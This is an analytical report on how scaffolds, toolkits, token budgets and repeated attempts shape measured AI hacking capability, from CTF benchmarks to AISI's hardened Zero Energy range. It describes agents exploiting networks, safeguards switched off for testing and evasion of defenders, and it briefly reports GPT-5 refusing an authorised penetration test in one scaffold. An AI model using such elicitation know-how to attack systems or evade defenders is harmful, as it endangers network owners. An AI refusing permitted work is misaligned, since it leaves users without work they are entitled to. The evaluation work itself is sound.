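The 37 successes measure the model and the toolkit together, and the toolkit was responsible for much of the result because it identified and exploited the flaws automatically. The networks also suited the toolkit. In an account of an earlier test on ten networks, Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had built some of the tools with those scenarios in mind, and that attacks on real networks would need new tools. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and all the attacks relied on known flaws.

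The comparison still shows that a command-line test can poorly predict what others will achieve with the same model. Incalmo was published, so a customer could have added it to Sonnet 4 without changing the model.

Anthropic later tested whether a newer model could manage without the toolkit. It used a simulation of the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, in which intruders entered through a known flaw in web software, found passwords, and copied data from 48 databases. Anthropic compared three set-ups:

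| Model | Tools | Result described |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Ordinary command-line tools | Gave up before finding the target machines |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Incalmo | Copied data from all 48 databases |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ordinary command-line tools | Copied data from at least two databases |

With ordinary tools, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and stopped without scanning the network it was supposed to attack. It completed the attack when the Incalmo toolkit handled the details, so Anthropic suggests that the model could already plan the attack but lacked the technical knowledge to carry it out. That is plausible, but the toolkit also limited the model's choices to useful ones, which must have made planning easier.

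In two of five trials, Sonnet 4.5 used its own knowledge to identify the web software and a serious flaw in it, then wrote working attack code. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. On five of the nine simulated networks in the full test, the model made no meaningful progress without the toolkit.

*AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, which opens by reporting that Claude models can attack networks of dozens of machines using only standard tools. The announcement later adds that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without the toolkit on "a minority of the networks", so a reader who stopped at the opening would overrate the model.

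The flaw's age also limits what the success can show. The flaw became public in 2017, about two months before the real intruders used it against Equifax, and people have had years to write about it since. Anthropic's page describes the attack code in one place as constructed from scratch and in another as a reproduction of an existing exploit. Both descriptions can be right, because a model can write out code it has learned without being given a copy. This ability threatens organisations that haven't repaired old flaws, as Equifax hadn't, but it isn't evidence that the model could discover a new one.

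Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, and newer models probably depend less on such a toolkit. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones three times in 2026, which is some evidence of this, although that is a different network.

### Separating the tools from the program that runs them

HexStrike-AI is an open-source program that gives a model access to more than 150 security tools. Gerard, Zeghaider and Guo (2026), in *Determinants and Limits of LLM Security-Tool Orchestration*, used it to study how much an agent's performance depends on the model and how much on everything around it. They tested three rules about which tools the agent could use and three pairings of a model with a client, which is part of the scaffold. They ran every combination on 86 challenges from picoCTF, a set of CTF tasks, for a total of 774 trials.

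Gerard and colleagues ran the same DeepSeek model through two clients, and one achieved 2.1 times the success of the other. Someone who knew only the model's name and its list of tools couldn't have predicted this difference. They showed the effect for only one model and say it may not hold for others.

The researchers then corrected faults in the existing tools, changed how the agent behaved, and added 11 new tools. The overall success rate rose from 55.4% to 72.0%, but these figures don't show how much of the increase came from the new tools rather than the repairs or the changes in behaviour. The researchers also tuned the fixes on the same challenges they used to measure the improvement.

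The measurement also favoured the fixes, because they re-ran only the trials that had failed. A trial that had failed by chance could succeed on the second run, but one that had succeeded by chance still counted as a success, so the success rate could rise but not fall. Their significance test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares the number of trials that improved with the number that got worse, and none could get worse.

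A smaller check gives some idea of how much luck was involved. Gerard and colleagues repeated 20 cases, for 60 runs in all, and 17 of the cases gave the same result every time. If luck alone turned 15% of the roughly 345 failed trials into successes, it would account for about 7 of the 17 percentage points gained. The fixes probably did help, but only fresh challenges or a full set of new runs could show how much.

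Gerard and colleagues conclude that the remaining failures came from the model's reasoning or the environment, not from missing tools. This agrees with the joint exercise, in which agents with a general-purpose tool performed nearly as well after losing another tool. Their conclusion also suggests that adding tools to an agent that already has 150 would have limited benefit.

Tool documentation can matter even less than the tools. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports 180 controlled runs in which cutting the documentation attached to the task to about a sixtieth of its length left the agent's performance about the same. The model had probably learned about common security tools in training, and the scaffold returned an error whenever a call had the wrong format, which could help the model correct some of its mistakes. An agent might well need the longer text for a company's private tool, which no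 model has read about. But it may know more about a familiar tool than a short description covers.

Some tools add something that an ordinary command line lacks. Many scaffolds run a command, collect its output and close it, but a debugger, which lets a programmer pause a running program and inspect it, has to stay open between instructions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reviews four agents for CTF tasks and concludes that support for such interactive tools improves results independently of the other changes the agents' designers made.

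The same survey compares two of these agents on the NYU CTF Bench, another public set of challenges. EnIGMA solved 13.5% of them. D-CIPHER, which divides the work among three agents so that each has less text to handle, solved 19.0%. The survey attributes the 5.5-percentage-point difference to this division of labour.

These scores may partly measure memory. *CTFusion* (2026) shows that the NYU challenges come from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. If a model was trained on some of the solutions, better tools could just help the agent carry out a solution it remembers.

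### Substitution, recall and creativity

An agent's way around a missing tool can reasonably be called creative if a competent person with the same equipment would probably not have thought of it. Starting Python from a command line doesn't meet this standard, because many programmers do it every day. Seah and colleagues call the workarounds "surprisingly simple".

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* describes a similar case. A 2025 prototype needed to read data that one of its tools had saved, but its existing tools couldn't do this properly. It downloaded and installed a small, standard program for reading such data, then carried on. A human tester would probably have done the same. The prototype also wrote its own scripts in several programming languages, but many of its tool calls failed because it supplied invalid inputs.

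Sonnet 4.5's attack on the simulated Equifax network took more skill. The model had to identify a particular web program from its signs, link it to a flaw, exploit that flaw to gain access, and then use that access to reach databases it couldn't contact directly. But the real intruders had followed much the same route in 2017, so the main achievement was more recall than creativity, although getting old knowledge to work on the target machine still took considerable work.

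Trying more varied things also doesn't necessarily make an agent more successful. When the institutes raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 on InterCode, the number of different tool calls it made rose by about 142%, but its average score fell by about 39%. Much of the extra variety was evidently useless. (The institutes attribute the decline to Model F in their list of key findings, but their analysis and charts describe Model E.)

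These experiments could hardly have detected creativity, so they are not good evidence that agents lack it. On a CTF task, an ingenious solution gets the same score as the standard one. The institutes studied the agents' transcripts, but they measured variety by counting distinct tool calls, so a command with a new typo counted as distinct. The Incalmo networks contained only known flaws, so an agent had no need to find a new one. A much better test would be to have agents build their own tools on a hardened network with no planted route to follow.

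"Routine substitution" accurately describes the cases these researchers examined. That is fairly good news for an operator, because someone who knows the computer can predict the substitute. Before relying on a missing tool as a safeguard, the operator can check whether another program on the machine does the same job and whether the agent has permission to install one.

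## Experiments that keep the model and change its scaffold or budget

If the library agent's scaffold passed on only the first 500 characters of each tool result, the word "completed" near the end of a long log would never reach the model. The model would fail at a task it could easily do, and you couldn't tell why from its list of tools. Anyone who builds a scaffold makes dozens of choices like this, including how much of the conversation the model can look back on, how many turns it gets, and what happens when it sends a command in the wrong format. The model's score depends on all of these choices, as well as on the token budget and number of attempts the tester sets.

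To measure how much the scaffold or budget matters, a researcher has to change only that and keep the model and tasks the same, but some of the best-known comparisons don't do this.

### A simple scaffold on old tasks

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, started from a scaffold with this same 500-character limit. The scaffold also allowed the agent only ten actions per task and showed it only the last five. They ran it on InterCode-CTF, the high-school-level tasks that the joint exercise later used.

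GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks in the paper that introduced them. Google DeepMind solved 24 of 81 with Gemini 1.0 and suggested that the model had little skill at this kind of attack. The best previous score was 72 of 100, by EnIGMA, the agent with support for interactive tools. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research solved 81 of 85 (95%) after some weeks of changes to their scaffold. They left out 15 tasks, mostly because these needed internet resources that no longer existed. Counting all 15 as failures would lower the score to 81%, still the highest of the four.

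The changes were ordinary. The new scaffold showed the model its whole history and up to 3,500 characters of each result, and allowed 30 turns. The researchers installed programs the model had tried to call but hadn't found. They also used ReAct, in which the model writes down its reasoning about the last result before it chooses the next action. Partway through, they had a stronger model, o1-preview, write a plan.

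A second model makes the comparison less clean, but Turtayev and colleagues also ran the scaffold with GPT-4o writing the plan:

| Scaffold, with GPT-4o as the only model | Attempts per task | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, 10 turns | 1 | 26 |
| Basic, 10 turns | 10 | 43 |
| Improved, 30 turns | 5 | 79 |

Repetition alone gained 17 tasks. The improved scaffold gained another 36 with half as many attempts.

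No single change accounts for the improvement. When the researchers undid the changes one at a time, removing a feature that made the model write its commands in a fixed format had the largest effect, reducing the number of solved tasks by eight. Going back to ten turns reduced it by four. They didn't try removing ReAct, which they considered the most important change, so its separate contribution is unknown.

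In the basic scaffold, with one attempt per task, GPT-4 solved 40 tasks and the newer GPT-4o only 26, so a tester might have concluded that the newer model was worse at hacking. Turtayev and colleagues give no score for GPT-4 in the improved scaffold, where the order could be different.

The tasks had been public for more than a year, and the models may have seen some of the answers. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those tasks may simply have been easy to guess. In another case, an agent used a web address that belonged to a different task. Memory probably raised the scores, but GPT-4o had the same memory in both scaffolds, so memory can't by itself explain the rise from 26 to 79. (More turns do give a model more chances to use what it remembers.)

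A score of 95% on school-level puzzles shows that the previous year's low scores were due to poor scaffolds as well as weak models, though it is very weak evidence of how agents would perform on real networks. Turtayev and colleagues cite a similar case, Google's Project Naptime, which raised the score on one of Meta's exploitation tests from 5% to 100% through the design of the agent.

### What XBOW's test of GPT-5 compared

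In August 2025, OpenAI judged gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning version of GPT-5, to be about as capable as its predecessor, o3, on security tasks. OpenAI ran the model 30 times on each of five simulated networks, and without hints it never reached the goal. A smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, reached it twice on one network. OpenAI thought this was probably because the larger model typically produced shorter solutions. The larger model's failures may therefore partly reflect a tendency to stop early, and OpenAI warns in the model's system card that scores like these probably understate what a model can do.

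Eight days later, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported very different results. XBOW sells a platform for automated penetration testing, in which a central coordinator directs a team of specialised agents, each with tools designed for language models. When XBOW replaced the platform's mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models with GPT-5, the pass rate on its internal tests rose from 55% to 79%. The doubling in the title refers to live targets, where the platform broke into nearly twice as many in the same limited time.

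De Moor and Ziegler don't dispute OpenAI's results. They argue that the platform brought out abilities that a test of the model by itself had missed. But XBOW kept its platform the same and changed the model, so what it measured was the effect of the model. Its argument needs results for the bottom row of this table:

| On XBOW's own tests | Sonnet and Gemini mix | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| In XBOW's platform | 55% | 79% |
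| In a plain scaffold | Not reported | Not reported |

If both models had scored 40% in a plain scaffold, the platform would have brought out some ability in GPT-5 that the plain scaffold hid. If GPT-5 had scored 74% there and the other model 50%, GPT-5 would be better at these tasks with or without the platform. The top row is consistent with both explanations. OpenAI's results can't be used to tell which is right, because OpenAI used different tasks and compared GPT-5 with o3.

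De Moor and Ziegler offer one indirect clue when they mention that o3 had been a disappointment in XBOW's platform. If GPT-5 and o3 performed about equally in OpenAI's scaffold but far apart in XBOW's, the platform may well have suited something that GPT-5 did better. They suggest that GPT-5 was better at writing long, correct sequences of commands that explored a target and, depending on the result, went straight on to the next step. It needed a median of 17 rounds to build a working exploit, compared with 24 for the older mix of models. But they give no score for o3, and they were describing their own product on tests that outsiders couldn't check.

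Irregular, a security firm that tested the model at OpenAI's request, reached a conclusion between the two. With 50 turns per attempt, GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It solved several that o3 had failed. OpenAI published these results in the same chapter as its own, so the system card already contained evidence that GPT-5 outperformed o3.

Irregular found that GPT-5 could plan and carry out several steps precisely, but not reliably. Sometimes the model identified the right approach but didn't follow it, either because it judged that the approach wouldn't work or because it pursued simpler ideas that failed. XBOW's platform sends agents at a target repeatedly and from different angles, which should help with this problem. That makes XBOW's explanation more plausible, but it is still a guess. Irregular still concluded that the model would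 be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

### One model in five scaffolds

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) made the kind of comparison that XBOW's test lacks. They ran GPT-5 in five scaffolds against one target, a large university's computer science networks of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals, paid $2,000 each, tested the same networks for up to ten hours. Each flaw earned points for its severity and for how hard it was to find and exploit.

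| Scaffold for GPT-5 | Time worked | Valid findings | Score | Professionals it beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 10 hours counted | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex | Under 20 minutes | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent | At most about 2 hours | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | None |
| Incalmo | Stalled early | None | 0 | None |
| MAPTA | Refused the task | None | 0 | None |

ARTEMIS is the researchers' own scaffold. A supervising model assigns jobs to sub-agents and gives each one tailored instructions. Another component tries to reproduce every finding before submitting it. The scaffold also keeps notes and can clear the conversation and continue from a summary, which lets it run for many hours.

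Much of its advantage may come from running longer. Codex reported that it was done before most of the professionals could have made much headway. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a better scaffold from that of a longer run, although a longer run requires a scaffold that can sustain it.

ARTEMIS with GPT-5 beat half the professionals, but it beat the fifth by only 53.2 points to 53.0. Codex fell 0.4 points short of beating a third professional. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are too small for proper statistical tests. The ranking of the scaffolds is more believable than the exact number of people each one beat.

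Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of 40 simulated networks with the Incalmo toolkit. On the university's real network, Incalmo got stuck at the first stage of exploration, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rigid plan of tasks. The same scaffold can therefore bring out much of a model's ability on one kind of network and none of it on another. GPT-5 refused a task in MAPTA that it accepted in ARTEMIS, so its score of zero in MAPTA doesn't measure its skill.

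On Cybench, a set of professional-level CTF tasks, ARTEMIS made almost no difference. GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, which corresponds to 18 and 17 of 37 tasks, and the researchers attributed the difference to chance. They hadn't expected a gain, because these tasks involve a single machine and ARTEMIS mainly helps with planning and organising long work. Palisade's large gain on CTF tasks is consistent with this, because its original scaffold hid most of the output from the model. A developer who tested scaffolds only on CTF tasks could easily underestimate how much they matter on a network.

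The ranking of models also changed between platforms. Lin and colleagues ran another version of ARTEMIS with a mix of models, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, using Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. It scored 95.2, beating nine of the ten professionals and finishing far ahead of GPT-5 in the same scaffold. In XBOW's platform, GPT-5 had beaten a mix that included Sonnet. This reversal could have several causes, since the targets and scoring differed and the mixed version of ARTEMIS cost $944 to run, compared with $291 for the GPT-5 version. Still, these results don't justify calling either model better at hacking without specifying the scaffold.

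ARTEMIS had plain weaknesses too. With GPT-5, five of its 11 reports were wrong. In one case, it took a web server's routine response for a successful login when the server had merely sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that they could reach through a graphical interface, and ARTEMIS missed it. (It also found a flaw that every professional missed, on an old server that their browsers refused to open.)

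The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once with some level of hint. They conclude that it had trouble spotting flaws but could exploit them once it knew where to look, which is an elicitation gap that extra tools would not close.

### Larger token budgets

Increasing an agent's token budget takes money but very little skill. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on its simulated networks by up to 59%.

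McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied this across seven benchmarks for AISI. For the five outside cybersecurity, they put six models through the same simple scaffold and compared the usual published budgets with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
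| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times the usual one barely improved scores. Gains on the two programming benchmarks were small because testers already use large budgets there.

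For the other two benchmarks, The Last Ones and a set of 71 CTF tasks, McFadyen and colleagues reused runs that AISI had collected earlier under similar but not identical conditions. Each of ten models had five attempts at each CTF task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving when they reached that limit, so their scores are only lower bounds on their ability. However, the test for "still improving" was lenient, requiring only that a model's success rate rise by at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens.

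In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget above 10 million tokens. In a set of 71, that would be about six tasks. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models could not solve them.

The same post reports that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. At that pace, reaching 60% would take another 5.6 doublings, or about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. Steady gains soon become expensive, but at the 50-million limit an average run still cost only about $10. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would therefore cost roughly $3,550 per model.

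A token limit cuts off long tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares how long a task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve it, for 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. It describes the relation as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

AISI's own example is steeper than an exponent of 1.0 implies. It puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week-long task at billions. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, an exponent of 1.0 gives 300,000 for an hour-long task, not millions. The example would fit better if AISI had fitted human time as a power of tokens instead. AISI lists the full analysis as forthcoming. The data also leave out every task that no agent solved within its budget. Those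 tasks probably need the most tokens, so the true relation may be steeper than the fitted one.

There is less doubt that agents can do more with a larger token budget. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, on fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also worked out each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds four times out of five. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also appeared faster with the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and every 40 to 50 days at the larger. These estimates come from one year's models and narrow tasks, so projecting them far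 ahead would be a mistake.

Attack and defence may also respond differently to extra spending. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that spending more raised success on Cybench, though the gains varied by model, but did not meaningfully improve results on a test of defensive investigation. On that test, an agent that had already missed the crucial data often just ran more searches.

Readers can seldom adjust published scores for these effects. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources of scores for the five non-cyber benchmarks, including developers' system cards, and found that 42 gave no token limit.

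### Why older models gained little

Before about November 2025, evaluators had some reason to keep budgets small. AISI explains that many earlier models soon stopped improving because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks. Model E, which often repeated itself in the joint exercise, had similar problems.

A simple calculation shows how much recovering from mistakes matters. Two hypothetical models each have a 2% chance of solving a task for every million tokens they use. One has an 8% chance per million tokens of making a mistake it never recovers from, and the other has a 1% chance. If *s* is the chance of success per million tokens, *d* the chance of a fatal mistake per million tokens and *n* the budget in millions of tokens, the chance of solving the task is *s*/(*s* + *d*) × (1 − (1 − *s* − *d*)ⁿ).

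| Token budget | Model that often gets stuck | Model that seldom gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 10 million | 13% | 18% |
| 50 million | 20% | 52% |

With 2.5 million tokens, the budget AISI used for its earlier estimates of progress, no practical test could distinguish these models. With 50 million, one succeeds more than twice as often as the other. The first model's success rate can never exceed 20%, because by then nearly all its unsuccessful runs can no longer succeed and extra tokens only prolong them.

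The numbers are invented, but the real results follow a similar pattern. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder CTF tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens on those they could solve. The success rate on Irregular's hard challenges rose from near zero to about 60% with later models. However, AISI notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

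Part of the change may come from the scaffold. A run of 50 million tokens is far more text than a model can read at once, so AISI used compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, this happened whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. AISI says it can't determine exactly how much of the change came from the model and how much from the scaffold, but old and new models had the same type of scaffold and the new ones gained more.

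Older models also gained, though less. The ten models still improving at 50 million tokens included o3, from April 2025. The smaller gains may not have seemed worth the money to an evaluator paying for every run.

To judge this, Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. With a very small budget, hardly any attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to runs that can no longer succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is what an economical attacker would spend. An attacker who cares more about success than money would spend more, so that budget doesn't mark the limit of what the model can do.

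### Counting the best of several attempts

An evaluator can also use a budget for repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which is the arithmetic behind pass@12 (*k* = 12). An agent with a 10% success rate therefore has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

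The score has gone from 10% to 65%, although the agent is no better at the task. Similarly, GPT-5's smaller version reached the goal on one of OpenAI's networks in 2 of 30 attempts, or about 7%. OpenAI's main measure for these networks is pass@12, which is usually calculated as the chance that 12 attempts picked at random from the 30 include at least one success. Here that chance is 65%.

The formula applies to one task at a time and can give a badly wrong estimate when used on an average success rate. With Palisade's basic scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks on a single attempt. If it had had the same 31% chance on every task, it would have solved about 83 of them within ten attempts, but it solved 43. On many of the tasks, the agent evidently lacked something that more attempts couldn't supply.

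Ten short attempts can also use as many tokens as one long one, and it isn't obvious which is better. In the invented example above, splitting 50 million tokens into ten runs of 5 million would raise the success rate of the model that often gets stuck from 20% to 57%, because each restart clears its earlier mistakes. The other model's rate would rise only from 52% to 63%. The example overstates the benefit of restarting, because a real agent loses its progress each time. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally benefited less from such splitting, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The researchers didn't run this comparison on the cyber tasks.

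*When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of coding tasks, found less benefit from long runs. After an agent had compacted its conversation a few times, its results improved no faster than those of independent attempts. On one puzzle, with 100 million tokens in total, three medium-length sessions did better than either one long session or ten short ones.

Whether it is fair to count only the best attempt depends on the use. It is fair when an attacker has a copy of the program on a private computer, because nobody notices the failures, the attacker can retry at will, and running an exploit shows whether it works. A CTF task resembles this situation.

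Judging an agent by the best of several attempts is less fair on a live network that defenders are monitoring. Suppose each failed attempt has a 20% chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out. The chance that an agent with a 10% success rate gets in within ten attempts falls from 65% to about 34%. This scoring is also unfair if the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models no feedback and counted only their first or last answer instead of their best, scores fell on most benchmarks. A firm using ARTEMIS would likewise have to work out which six of its 11 reports were real.

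A comparison between models must count attempts and computation the same way for each. *CT0* (2026), which describes a model built for security work, rejects any comparison between the best of several long attempts and a single attempt on a fixed budget, because the extra computation may explain the entire difference.

The right number also depends on who is using it. An attacker who tries ten similar companies once each, with a 10% chance of success at each, has a 65% chance of breaking into at least one. A government worried about total harm needs the 65% figure, while a company deciding how much to spend on its own defences needs the 10% risk that it faces itself.

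## Tests on simulated networks with no planned route

The designers of a CTF task or a typical cyber range build in a route for the attacker to find. In 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular ran tests with no planned route. They gave agents a goal on a hardened network, or on ordinary commercial products, and left them to look for a way in.

### What a planted path can show

Suppose the library's IT contractor wants to know whether an agent could get into the staff pay records. She leaves a password in an old backup file and checks whether the agent finds and uses it. If it does, she learns that the agent can search files and recognise a password. She still doesn't know whether it could have got in without the password, because it had no reason to try anything harder.

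Designers have good reasons to build a route into the network. It guarantees that the test has a solution, so a failure is evidence about the agent. It also lets them give credit for partial progress, and Ghanem mentions predetermined checkpoints as one way to do this. But an agent that took a different route could miss the checkpoints and score low even if it did well.

The 32 steps of The Last Ones follow a planted path. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The rise from 3 to 6 may be due to chance. Two identical agents with nine successes between them in ten runs each would have scores at least three apart about 37% of the time.

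The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before, even though it has only seven steps, so the length of a planted path is a poor guide to its difficulty.

These agents didn't know the path in advance, and one unreliable step could ruin a whole attempt, so completing either range took real skill. But even a perfect score would only show that an agent could find weaknesses planted for it to find, not what it could do on a network whose builders had tried to leave no way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that, after the April test, AISI planned to simulate networks of that kind, with endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

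### How AISI built Zero Energy

The hardest of the ranges that followed is Zero Energy, and AISI published its first results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three separate Active Directory forests, for corporate, management and research systems. (Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing a company's accounts and computers, and a forest is a group of them with its own administrators.)

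The defences resemble those of a careful company. Help Net Security lists single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on individual computers. AISI and the US security firm SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure the range. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which takes this detail from another outlet's summary.

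A network can have a way in that nobody planned, because commercial software contains flaws its users don't know about, and two settings that are each safe alone may be unsafe together. But AISI couldn't be sure in advance that Zero Energy had a solution.

Each agent started without login details on a network-connected machine running Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers. Its goal was administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. To prove it had this control, the agent had to submit the password hash of the main administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and this one works as a reusable credential, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* explains. AISI gave the agents no hints. Because the hash was either right or wrong, AISI could score an agent whatever route it took, including one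 that nobody had thought of.

AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September.

The institute had underestimated AI models before. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat that trend as well. Because its forecasts keep missing in the same direction, they are probably too cautious. But the Zero Energy prediction may also have failed partly because the range that the agents attacked was easier than the one AISI had meant to build.

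### What the agents did there

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure problem cut short the twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate but not of a perfect one, since an agent that succeeds in 78% of runs would still succeed in all twelve about 5% of the time.

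GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens per run, so at least half its runs needed more than 50 million, the limit AISI had set for its harder CTF tasks. With that limit, an evaluator would have recorded success in at most six of the 12 runs.

The newer model's cost was 61% lower, but OpenAI had also cut its prices. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company gives token prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, and 60% below for cached input, which is text the model has already processed at an earlier step. At $168 for 73.1 million tokens, the average price was about $2.30 per million, which is possible only if at least three-quarters of the tokens were cached. The same run at GPT-6 Astra's prices would have cost about $240. Cheaper tokens therefore account for roughly $70 of the $261 difference, and the rest came from the newer model reaching the goal with fewer tokens or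 a cheaper mix of them. (This treats the median cost and the median token count as belonging to one run.)

The agents' methods were more surprising than their scores. According to AISI's technical report, the agents designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the hardened services and combined what they learned on different systems. They also built tools and repaired broken ones. The work drew on cryptography, operating system internals, and analysis of protocols (the rules programs use to exchange messages).

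Suppose a library's lending program rejects a request and returns only an error code. An agent might guess that the program checks the borrower's number before the password. To test this, it could send one request with a false borrower number and another with a false password, then compare the errors. Whatever the result, the agent would learn something about the program that its manual may not mention, and could use it to plan the next experiment.

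Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI gave the agents no internet access during the tests, so they couldn't look up an answer or download a missing program, as the 2025 prototype did when it needed to read some saved data. Building a tool for an unfamiliar service is also very different from starting Python from a command line, so "routine substitution" no longer seems the right description.

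AISI calls the work original and experimental security research and says it had not seen such behaviour before, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The behaviour may be new partly because of the range. An agent on The Last Ones had little need for research, because the designers had left a weakness at each stage. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, where it also needed to do research, so the behaviour evidently depends on the newer models' abilities too.

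It is less certain whether the agents' routes would have surprised an expert. The people who built the range didn't foresee them, but builders often overlook flaws in their own work, and reviewing a design is a different job from attacking the finished network. A better comparison would give professional testers the same starting machine and a few days. If they found the same routes, the agents' work would still be skilled, but less original than AISI's description suggests.

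### Conditions that favoured the agents

AISI switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the results don't show what a customer could do with the public versions. That difference may not last long. Peter Haigh of the NCSC says open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the leading models by four to six months, and he expects some to have similar cyber abilities during 2027.

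The absence of human defenders matters more. Zero Energy had automatic endpoint protection, but no security team to investigate an alarm or shut an intruder out. Suppose a team had a 10% chance of noticing the agent in any given hour. An agent that needed 15.4 hours would finish unnoticed about 20% of the time, compared with 57% at the pace of the fastest run and 1% at GPT-6 Astra's median pace. The 10% is invented, and a real team's chance would depend on how much noise the agent made. Agents on Zero Energy had no reason to be quiet because there was no team to hide from, so their results don't show how quiet they could be.

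Some evidence suggests that the newer models have not improved much at hiding. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 52% on a set of evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Diario TI reports that Haigh also thinks defenders could detect attacks like these, though detection helps only if they react in time.

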